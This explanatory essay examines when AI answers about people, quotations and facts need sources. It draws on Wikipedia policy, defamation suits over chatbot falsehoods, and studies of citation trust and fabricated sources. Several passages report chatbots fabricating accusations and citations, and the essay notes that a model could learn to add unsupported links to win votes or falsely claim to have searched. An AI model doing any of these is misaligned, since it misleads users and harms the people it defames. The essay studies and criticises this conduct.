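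Three days later, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but left the accusation in place. It stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, and copies on two other websites lasted about three weeks longer. A manager at a delivery company in Nashville eventually admitted that he had written it as a joke for a colleague.

The hedge "Nothing was ever proven" was true, but it didn't help Seigenthaler because it implied that there had been something to prove. A model that writes "there are unproven claims that Askernes took a bribe" makes the same insinuation. A hedge may be an acceptable substitute for a source when the claim is about the cost of a bridge, but not when it is an accusation.

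In December 2005, Wikipedia created a separate policy for articles about living people, called "Biographies of living persons". A 2024 version requires editors to remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious material "immediately and without waiting for discussion", and editors who persistently break this rule risk being blocked. Elsewhere on Wikipedia, an unsourced contentious statement might keep its "citation needed" tag for years.

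The policy applies to contentious material whether it is negative, positive or neutral. Positive claims also need care, because an invented medal can harm the person who supposedly won it. If readers later learn that Askernes never received the medal, they may assume she lied about it.

According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors also considered "do no harm" as a rule of thumb while developing the policy. A sourcing rule is easier to apply, because an editor can look for a source without predicting who will be hurt. But it doesn't protect privacy. Askernes's home address may appear in a public register, but that alone is no reason for a model to repeat it. The policy therefore includes a separate instruction for editors to respect the subject's privacy.

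A model can't copy the policy exactly, because the reader sees an accusation before anyone can remove it. The nearest equivalent is not to make the accusation. A chatbot's accusation is also harder for its subject to discover, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Everyone who looked up Seigenthaler saw the same article, so a friend could warn him about it, but Askernes might never find out what a chatbot tells people about her.

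### What the courts have decided

People and companies have begun to sue over false statements by AI. These six cases show the range of outcomes by late 2026. The plaintiffs say the statements in the second column are false.

| Case | What the AI's answer stated | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
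| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | Sent back to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault | Judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | Judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
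| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | Court issued an injunction in May 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | A campaign group got much of its money from the federal government | Court issued an injunction in September 2025 |

Two other disputes never reached a ruling. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Robby Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, first sued Meta over claims that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. In Australia, the mayor Brian Hood threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he was convicted in a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. He did not sue.

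### Does a warning excuse a false accusation?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and *Walters* is the main authority for treating that notice as a defence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer, quoted in Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, described the radio host Mark Walters as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this.

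*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's reasons for ruling against Walters. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He also knew that its training had ended before the lawsuit began, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

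Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent. The court reasoned that knowing a product can make mistakes isn't negligence, because otherwise nobody could operate a language model. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice" as well, which in US law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The court found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users ruled this out. Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

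Walters had compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who passes on a story while admitting it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). AEI (2025) defended the ruling, arguing that it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and that a newspaper that printed the accusation would still be easier to sue.

The gossip comparison seems more accurate for ordinary readers. Riehl was a sceptical journalist connected to the foundation, and he could check the claim. Someone looking up a possible employer may know nothing about the person and have no reason to doubt the answer. A general warning also applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't learn from it that the accusation is the part to check. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind will fail if such warnings are sufficient.

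A source requirement would have prevented the problem, because ChatGPT would have had to decline to summarise the lawsuit unless it had the text.

In the Delaware case, Google relied on *Walters* and has so far failed. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026) lists 22 statements from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025. Starbuck says the tools fabricated both the statements and the sources given for them. Google does not contend that any of the statements were true, but argued that its warnings should have kept any reasonable person from relying on them. The judge had no evidence of what warning each user had seen and left the question for later. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*, doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement.

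Starbuck has another argument that Walters lacked. He says he complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. A refusal to correct a known error can be evidence of actual malice. Even so, the ruling means only that Starbuck's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of routinely misrepresenting the truth about him. The judge accepted the allegation for now because, at this stage, Delaware requires only that it be possible. A source requirement would have prevented the model from giving the figure unless it could cite a record of those conversations.

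German courts have been less willing to accept that readers should know not to rely on a chatbot's claims. In the Hamburg case, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X that Campact received a high share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI was not excused by the fact that a chatbot had written the post, and that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Since the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but offered no evidence.

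Where defamation law requires whoever makes an accusation to be able to support it, the law comes close to requiring a source. Wikipedia places the same burden on its editors. In the United States, by contrast, a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which is hard to do when no human wrote the sentence.

### Do links excuse it?

Several of these false statements came with citations. Grok's post cited the news programme *Tagesschau* and "Bundestag reports", but didn't identify a broadcast or a document. A reader could spend weeks searching the German parliament's publications and still not be sure that the claim about Campact was missing from all of them.

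James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim and similar claims continued to appear in 2026. Keene tried to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*, so the AI may have confused the two men.

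Hood's case looks similar. Both men were connected to the crimes, but the AI apparently got their roles wrong. A model trained on text that often puts a name near the word "bribery" may learn the connection without learning who paid whom. An accusation therefore needs a source that states what the person did, not one that merely mentions the person and the crime together.

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, also alleges that the sources Google's AI cited did not support what it said about the company, according to Quinn Emanuel. The company is seeking more than $100 million. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had backed out after reading a claim in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. If the allegations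 are right, the links did not stop those customers from believing the claim.

No court appears to have decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. 報新聞 found no state ruling on the merits by 15 November 2026.

The fullest discussion of links is in the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one of the publishers together with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with a similarly named company. The first source it linked was a law firm's warning about that other company, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

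Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. Newspapers are liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The court added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

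The judgment gives two more arguments that bear on a source requirement. Google could have checked the overview against the linked pages without contacting anyone. The publishers also had nobody else to sue, because the accusation appeared only in the overview and not on any of the linked websites.

According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judgment suggests that a company may have to check an answer against its sources once someone complains. A model should check its sources before it makes an accusation, since most people will never know there is something to complain about.

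The ruling may be overturned, because it was not final and Google planned to appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google has repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify". *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual.

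Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a claim against Google over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The court stressed that a link to a search result supported each statement, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). This suggests that accurate citations can help a company. But the case was about trademarks, not reputation, and nobody had accused the perfume maker of anything, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a well-sourced accusation.

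### Complaints about accuracy

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to keep the personal data they handle accurate, even if an error harms nobody's reputation. It protects only human beings, so LG München I did not apply it to the publishers.

The privacy group noyb has invoked this duty in complaints against OpenAI. In 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In 2025, it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The invented story correctly included his home town and how many children he had, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him.

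In noyb's view, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The group also reported that the murder story stopped appearing once ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people. Retrieval seems to have solved the immediate problem, although noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model.

### Invented speakers and altered quotations

A quotation can be false because the words were invented or because the speaker doesn't exist. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described the second problem in a post that Techdirt republished. A website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. After the EFF contacted the site, it published an article quoting an invented executive director of the group, "Jared Cohen".

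The EFF suspects that AI wrote the articles but hasn't confirmed it. The site describes its reporting as "grounded in verifiable sources and public documents". Since the EFF is real and often comments on technology, readers had little reason to doubt that the people quoted worked there. Some might have searched for the director's name and found a real Jared Cohen, who used to run a unit at Google. A model that quotes someone therefore needs a source for the speaker's role as well as for the words.

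Altered quotations are harder to detect because most of the words are genuine. If a model shortens Askernes's remark to "I would change nothing", she did say those four words, but the quotation now omits her doubts about the railings. The Reuters rule on trimming quotations would forbid this cut. The safest method for a model is to copy the whole sentence and link to the source.

A paraphrase needs the same source as a quotation, as *Leiske v. Kidd* showed. A quotation must match the source word for word, while a paraphrase must match its meaning, which may depend on the sentences around it. "Askernes has doubts about the railings" is a fair paraphrase of her remark, but "Askernes admits that the railings are dangerous" is not, because her doubts might be about their colour.

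Interpretation goes a step further than paraphrase. The German investigative outlet Correctiv summarised a meeting in Potsdam as being about a "master plan" to expel German citizens. Two of the men who attended sued. Excerpts in the court's written reasons, Landgericht Hamburg (2025), show that the article gave a speaker's own words about which groups should leave Germany, including citizens who had not assimilated, then introduced its reading with "put differently".

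The court dismissed the suits, according to Particle.news' *Hamburg Court Dismisses Suits Against Correctiv Over Potsdam Report*. It found that nobody at the meeting had literally called for the expulsion of German citizens, but that readers could distinguish the verbatim quotations from the outlet's evaluation of them. The evaluation was a protected opinion based on detailed quotations.

If a chatbot repeated only a summary of someone's views, readers couldn't distinguish the summary from what the person said. When a chatbot characterises someone's views, it should quote or link to the words the characterisation is based on, and say whose characterisation it is.

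### Public figures, the dead and people who share a name

US law makes it harder for public figures to win defamation cases, but this doesn't justify relaxing a source requirement for claims about them. The law is meant to keep the fear of lawsuits from discouraging criticism. Journalists write a great deal about prominent people, so a model can usually find a source for a true claim. It will often find none for a private person, and then it has little justification for repeating an accusation.

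The common-knowledge exemption can still cover some claims of wrongdoing. Any general reference work confirms that the financier Bernard Madoff pleaded guilty to running a vast fraud, and a model without a search tool should be allowed to assert it. But the exemption should cover only convictions, admissions and findings that nobody seriously disputes, because a rumour can be just as widely known as a conviction.

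False claims do less harm to the dead, and English and American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for defaming them. Wikipedia's policy still covers some people who died recently, presumably because their families and colleagues are affected. But a source is more important for quotations from the dead, because Abraham Lincoln can't deny an invented remark as Askernes could.

Fictional characters can't be harmed, so only the ordinary triggers apply to them, but a model can still misquote them. Many people attribute "Elementary, my dear Watson" to Sherlock Holmes, though the line isn't in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. Characters based on real people need more care, since events shown in *Black Bird* may not have happened to the real Keene.

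A link alone doesn't prevent a model from confusing people who share a name. Suppose a court convicted another Tove Askernes, an accountant, of fraud. A model that cites the judgment for a claim about the engineer has cited a genuine document that contains the name and the crime. The source requirement should therefore include a check that the source concerns the same person, by matching a second detail such as her profession or town. This is feasible, since by the time of the Munich judgment Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

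### What the user has already supplied

If a clerk writes that she saw Askernes accept an envelope of cash and asks for help with a letter to the police, the model needs no outside source, because the clerk is making the accusation and can answer for it. The model should keep to what she says she saw, and shouldn't call the cash a proven bribe or add an amount.

A question is different, because the person asking it usually doesn't know the answer. Someone who asks "Why did Askernes go to prison?" assumes a conviction that may never have happened. The Munich overview answered a search containing the word "scam" with "Yes", although the word had come from Google's own autocomplete. A model should check any accusation in a question.

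When the user supplies a document, the model can cite it, but only for what it contains. The model should also say that the document is its source, since the document may be a draft, a forgery or one side of a dispute.

### Does the rule protect the powerful?

Rich people and large companies can threaten journalists with lawsuits, and if nobody dares to publish a story, a model has no source to cite. Companies that run chatbots may also become too cautious. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines will stop naming businesses when the information about them is ambiguous. Grünecker warns that making companies liable for every answer could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

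A source requirement is narrower than a ban on criticism, as two Hamburg cases involving Campact show. In one, the group stopped Grok's claim about its funding, for which xAI offered no evidence. In the other, Campact faced an injunction over a satirical slogan calling the businessman Theo Müller a supporter of the far-right party AfD. The court let the slogan stand as an opinion based on Müller's public statements, according to Particle.news' *Hamburg Court Lets Campact Call Theo Müller an AfD Supporter*. In a 2024 newspaper interview, Müller had placed himself "somewhere in between" an observer and a sympathiser. Under a source requirement, a model could repeat Campact's criticism by attributing it to the group and linking to the interview.

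The rule would prevent a model from reporting wrongdoing that nobody has published, but this loses little that a reader could safely have relied on, because a model has no informants of its own. If it can find no document that makes the accusation, it has only a pattern in its training text, and such patterns may be why a model described Hood, a whistleblower, as a convict.

A more serious difficulty is that powerful institutions produce many of the sources. A government that jails a journalist on a false charge of fraud also publishes the charge, the verdict and a press release, while her denial may appear only on a small website abroad. If any retrievable document were enough to support a claim, a model could accuse the journalist more easily than it could accuse the government.

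The model should therefore look for a denial and, unless the accusation is well established, name the accuser, as Reuters reporters had to. A document showing that the government charged the journalist with fraud supports saying that it charged her, but not that she is a fraudster. To state in its own voice that Askernes took a bribe, the model would need something like her confession, or the judgment of a court that readers have reason to trust.

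## Which claims do readers want sourced, and does a citation help them?

Newspapers, courts and Wikipedia's editors decide on readers' behalf which claims need a source. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, instead showed 402 paid participants pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. They then gave the same pairs to 11 language models.

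### What people chose

Wikipedia editors had tagged each sentence for some fault. Ando and Harada sorted 19 kinds of tag into eight groups: unsourced medical claims, doubtful claims, biased claims, missing information (such as who or when), vague wording, unclear wording, jargon, and mistakes copied from a source. Each pair combined sentences from two different groups. To catch careless participants, the researchers repeated two items in each batch and accepted only consistent answers. They removed 404 of the original 3,000 pairs because these contained something other than a sentence, which left 2,596.

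People preferred medical sentences to those in every other group. They chose medical sentences over vague ones 75.9% of the time and over jargon, the closest comparison, 57.3% of the time. Preferences among the other groups were less clear. For example, people chose unclear sentences over those with missing information 58.0% of the time, and Ando and Harada infer that readers want clarity before detail. But there were only about 93 pairs for each combination of groups, so that figure has a margin of error of around 10 percentage points. The preference for medical sentences is more reliable because it appears in all seven comparisons.

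The researchers also looked at three kinds of sentence that cut across the groups. This table shows how often people and some of the models chose each kind:

| | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
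| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose sentences with numbers at nearly the same rate as people. Mistral Small chose them 22.6% less often than people did, and Llama 70B chose sentences with names 20.1% less often than people did. Across all pairs, most models made the same choice as the participant about 60% of the time. DeepSeek did best at 62.7%, while the smallest model, Llama 1B, got 50.0%, no better than guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

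Ten of the 11 models chose sentences tagged "citation needed" more often than people did. Ando and Harada treat this as a bias learned from training on Wikipedia, where the tag is common. But the tag means that an editor who had seen the whole article judged that the claim needed a source, so the models' choices may have been right.

### Weaknesses of the survey

Only one person judged each pair, so the data don't show how often two people would agree, which makes the 60% figure hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of people would choose the same sentence in each pair. A model that always picked the popular choice would then agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A second person would agree with the first only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is lower than DeepSeek's rate.

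Another problem is that participants could only choose which of two sentences should get a citation. Someone who read a vague or garbled sentence may have wanted it rewritten instead, but had no way to say so. Participants also had to choose one sentence even if both needed a source, or neither did. The results therefore rank kinds of sentence but don't show at what point in the ranking a citation should be required.

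Ando and Harada say that people typically demand citations for names. A rate of 51.7% doesn't support this, since choosing at random would give about 50%. The category is also very broad, covering both "Askernes designed the footbridge" and "Askernes took a bribe". The models' results are more worrying. Nine of the 11 chose the sentence with a name less than half the time, as if a name made a source less necessary.

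### Training models on these preferences

Ando and Harada trained five of the models on 1,206 of the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make the option people preferred more likely and the other less likely. They then tested the models on 1,288 other pairs.

Agreement with people rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B. These are relative changes, so Llama 1B improved from 50% to only about 56%. Agreement fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B, and chance could explain both falls. On average, agreement rose by 5.76%.

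The paper calls these gains consistent, but two of the five models didn't improve. Still, Mistral Large agreed with people about 65% of the time after training, so the preferences contained something a model could learn. The paper breaks down the results by the eight groups of tags, so it doesn't show whether training made the models give more weight to numbers and names.

### Demand is different from error and harm

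Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only which claims readers want sourced. A source requirement should also depend on which claims models get wrong and whom the errors hurt, and readers can't easily judge either. A reader who could tell that a model had the wrong opening date for the Orrevik footbridge would have little need for a source. Readers also can't see that a model is less reliable on some kinds of detail than on others. Dates and quantities both look like numbers to a reader, but GPT-4o got dates wrong about twice as often.

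A survey of readers also leaves out the people the claims are about. Someone who asks a chatbot about the footbridge may not care whether the bribery accusation has a source, but Tove Askernes does. Participants may have favoured medical sentences so strongly and sentences with names so weakly because a wrong medical claim can hurt the reader, whereas a false accusation mostly hurts someone else. Ando and Harada didn't test this explanation.

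Developers can reasonably use readers' preferences to decide how to display sources, such as which links to show in full and which to hide behind a small mark. But they shouldn't stop requiring a source for accusations just because few readers ask for one.

### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Experiments suggest that citations make readers somewhat more trusting, even when the citations are bad. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five. The citations were either pages that Google had found for the answer or random pages from other people's questions.

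People trusted answers with citations more than those without, but five citations earned no more trust than one. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. According to the paper, random citations still increased trust overall, but not when people checked them. When participants had checked the random citations, answers scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

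In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer before the software searched for pages to cite. Even the relevant citations were therefore not faithful, because the answers were not based on the cited pages. Participants had no way to know this, and they gave the answers with citations extra trust.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. They took answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and showed them with links to some participants and without links to others. Links raised trust by only 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, though the effect was larger for people without a college degree.

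For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.021, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, but the other links in each answer were still sound, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were invalid.

The researchers did not change the other two answers because Google had already made mistakes in them. Its answer about government policies to fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who read the title could have seen the problem. Inflation was still one of only three topics on which links significantly increased trust.

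Participants did react when the answer itself showed which statements were doubtful. Another group saw answers without links, in which green highlighting meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 lower for trust than answers with both colours, a far bigger effect than a bad link had. Readers apparently respond to a failed check when someone else has done it and shows them the result.

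### Do people reward the number of citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which answers people prefer. Visitors to a website asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks and estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

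People tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Ding and colleagues found no benefit from five citations over one, but their participants rated one answer at a time. Someone comparing two answers side by side can easily notice that one has more links. The voting data is also only correlational. An answer with many citations may be more thorough in other ways, and people also preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334). Many of the irrelevant citations in the voting data were close to the subject, so they were less obviously wrong than the random ones Ding and colleagues used.

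The voters also disliked citations to Wikipedia (coefficient −0.071) but liked citations to social media (0.057). Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too out of date for questions about current events. That is a sensible reason to prefer another source for last night's football score, but a poor reason to cite a social media post for the bribery accusation.

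A model trained to win such votes could learn to add links whether or not they supported its claims. Its citations would then support those claims less often, while users' ratings rose.

### How often do readers open the sources?

A reader can discover most bad citations by opening them, but few people do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and participants clicked on a source cited in the overview in just 1% of visits to those pages.

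People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an AI Overview appeared, doing so in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session 26% of the time with an overview and 16% without one. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for how people had worded their searches and for each person's habits. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the overviews caused these differences.

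The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources in each overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, reports that 88% of the overviews cited three or more. Many searches are also about trivial matters that nobody needs to check, so the figure doesn't show how often people open a source before they take a medicine or repeat an accusation.

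People in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked more often, although checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues think distrust leads people to check, but seeing an irrelevant address could also cause distrust.

Hedging an answer might encourage readers to check its source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. The participants opened the source 30% of the time when the answer was unhedged and 70% when it began with "I'm not sure". With only six participants, this result is just a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

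Readers who don't open the links miss many faulty citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models with web search. They compared more than 760,000 citations with the cited pages, using a language model whose verdicts agreed well with people's. In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted the page or made a claim that wasn't there. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

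These two problems often affected different models. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source 8.0% of the time and misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, while Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable source 30.1% of the time and misrepresented 12.3%. A reader who sees a link to a government website but doesn't open it may therefore think the claim is better supported than it is. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on subjects such as medicine, law and money as on other subjects. Ando and Harada's participants wanted citations most for medical claims.

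A source requirement can still help readers who never click the links. If the model has to find a supporting passage before it makes a claim, it will leave out some of the claims it would otherwise have invented. This protection depends on the model actually doing the check. Researchers and journalists can also open the links later.

### Sources written by machines

Opening a link doesn't help much if a language model also wrote the page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and collected the pages the tools cited. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, an AI-writing detector classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

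The true share may be higher, because the detector missed AI text more often than it wrongly flagged human writing. In the researchers' tests, it flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. Most of the AI-generated pages came from websites that the tools seldom cited. The 25 most-cited sites, which included Wikipedia and government pages, accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. So a reader is most likely to find an AI-generated source on a website they have never heard of.

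AI search may even favour AI-generated pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes research by Kakimov and others on searches about subjects that can affect people's health or finances. They found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after adjusting for search ranking.

AI search doesn't necessarily cite worse websites than ordinary search. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and found that the websites cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results shown with them. But a credible website can still have an inaccurate page, and a page isn't false just because a machine wrote it.

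A machine-written page may have no better basis than the model's own memory. Suppose a chatbot invents the figure of 4.2 million crowns for the footbridge, a travel website publishes it in an AI-written article, and a second chatbot cites that article. The article exists, it opens, and it has a passage that clearly supports the claim. The figure now passes all four tests of a retrievable source, although nobody has looked at the council's accounts. The website that quoted invented staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation would pass these tests too.

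### Sources that copy one another

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easily this can happen with a false medical claim. The team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. They posted two fake studies of it on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review. Several popular chatbots then told people with sore, itchy eyes that they might have it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

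A chatbot that cited the fake studies would have met the source requirement, because both studies were available at the time and described the condition. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls it "painfully obvious" that the information was wrong, so a careful human reader would probably have noticed. The chatbots evidently didn't, and checking only whether the page supports the claim wouldn't have caught the error.

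The false claim then reached a peer-reviewed journal. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a model could have cited both the original studies and a peer-reviewed paper to support the claim. Wikipedia requires more than one high-quality source for surprising claims like this, but that rule works only if the second source has its own evidence.

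Invented references can spread in the same way. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking scientific papers, mentions an investigation that found the same fabricated reference in 16 independent papers. A model that searched for the title would find 16 apparently respectable papers citing it. The model could avoid this mistake by trying to open the cited work, which would fail the first test because it doesn't exist.

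Wikipedia can become part of the same loop. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites 2024 research which found that more than 5% of new Wikipedia articles contained passages probably written by AI. Developers train their models on Wikipedia, so a model's mistake could enter an article and then be repeated by later models. A later model might produce a cost for the footbridge from its training and find the same figure on Wikipedia. The match would look like confirmation, even though both figures could come from a single invention.

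A model should therefore trace an important claim to a source with direct evidence for it, such as the council for the cost of a bridge or a clinical study for the existence of a disease. It should also count sources that copy one another as one source. Ten travel websites that repeat the figure of 4.2 million crowns are weaker evidence than one page of the council's accounts.

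## What should a model do when it can find no source?

Suppose that the council has never put its accounts online, and that a model's searches find no other document giving the cost or opening date of the Orrevik footbridge. A user has asked for both. The model's memory supplies 4.2 million crowns and 9 May 2009, but a source requirement forbids it to simply assert them. It has four other ways to deal with the cost:

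| Response | What the user reads | What the user gains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | Nothing about the cost | A shorter answer with no invented figure | Any sign that something is missing |
| Back off | "It cost several million crowns" | A rough idea of the scale | The detail, and the vaguer claim may be wrong too |
| State it as unsourced memory | "I recall 4.2 million crowns, but I have no source for that" | A figure to check | Protection if the figure is wrong and someone repeats it |
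| Decline and report the search | "I searched the council's website and found no accounts for the bridge" | Knowledge of where not to look | An answer that the model may have had right |

Leaving a claim out works well for details that nobody asked about. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to omit inessential details they are uncertain of. For example, an explanation of suspension bridges doesn't need the cost of a particular bridge. But someone who asks for the cost and gets a paragraph about cables can't tell whether the model overlooked the question or had no figure.

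A detail the model remembers but can't source can still give the user a lead. If the model remembers that an event happened in May 2009, for example, the user knows which month of the local newspaper to read first. But people may copy a figure and leave out the warning that the model found no source for it, so the model should put both in the same sentence.

Declining is more useful if the model also tells the user how to find the answer. One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program calculates from text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so the model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that calculates the hash. For the footbridge, it could suggest writing to the council's archive.

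A model can falsely claim to have searched as easily as it can invent a date, so the software should list the searches the model actually ran. A model with no search tool should say that it hasn't looked, because "I found no source" implies that it searched.

For ordinary dates and costs, the best answer usually combines the last two responses, with the model reporting what it searched and then giving the figure it remembers as a lead to check. Similarly, the test prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) requires a model that answers "I don't know" to then give its best guess and a number for its confidence in that guess.

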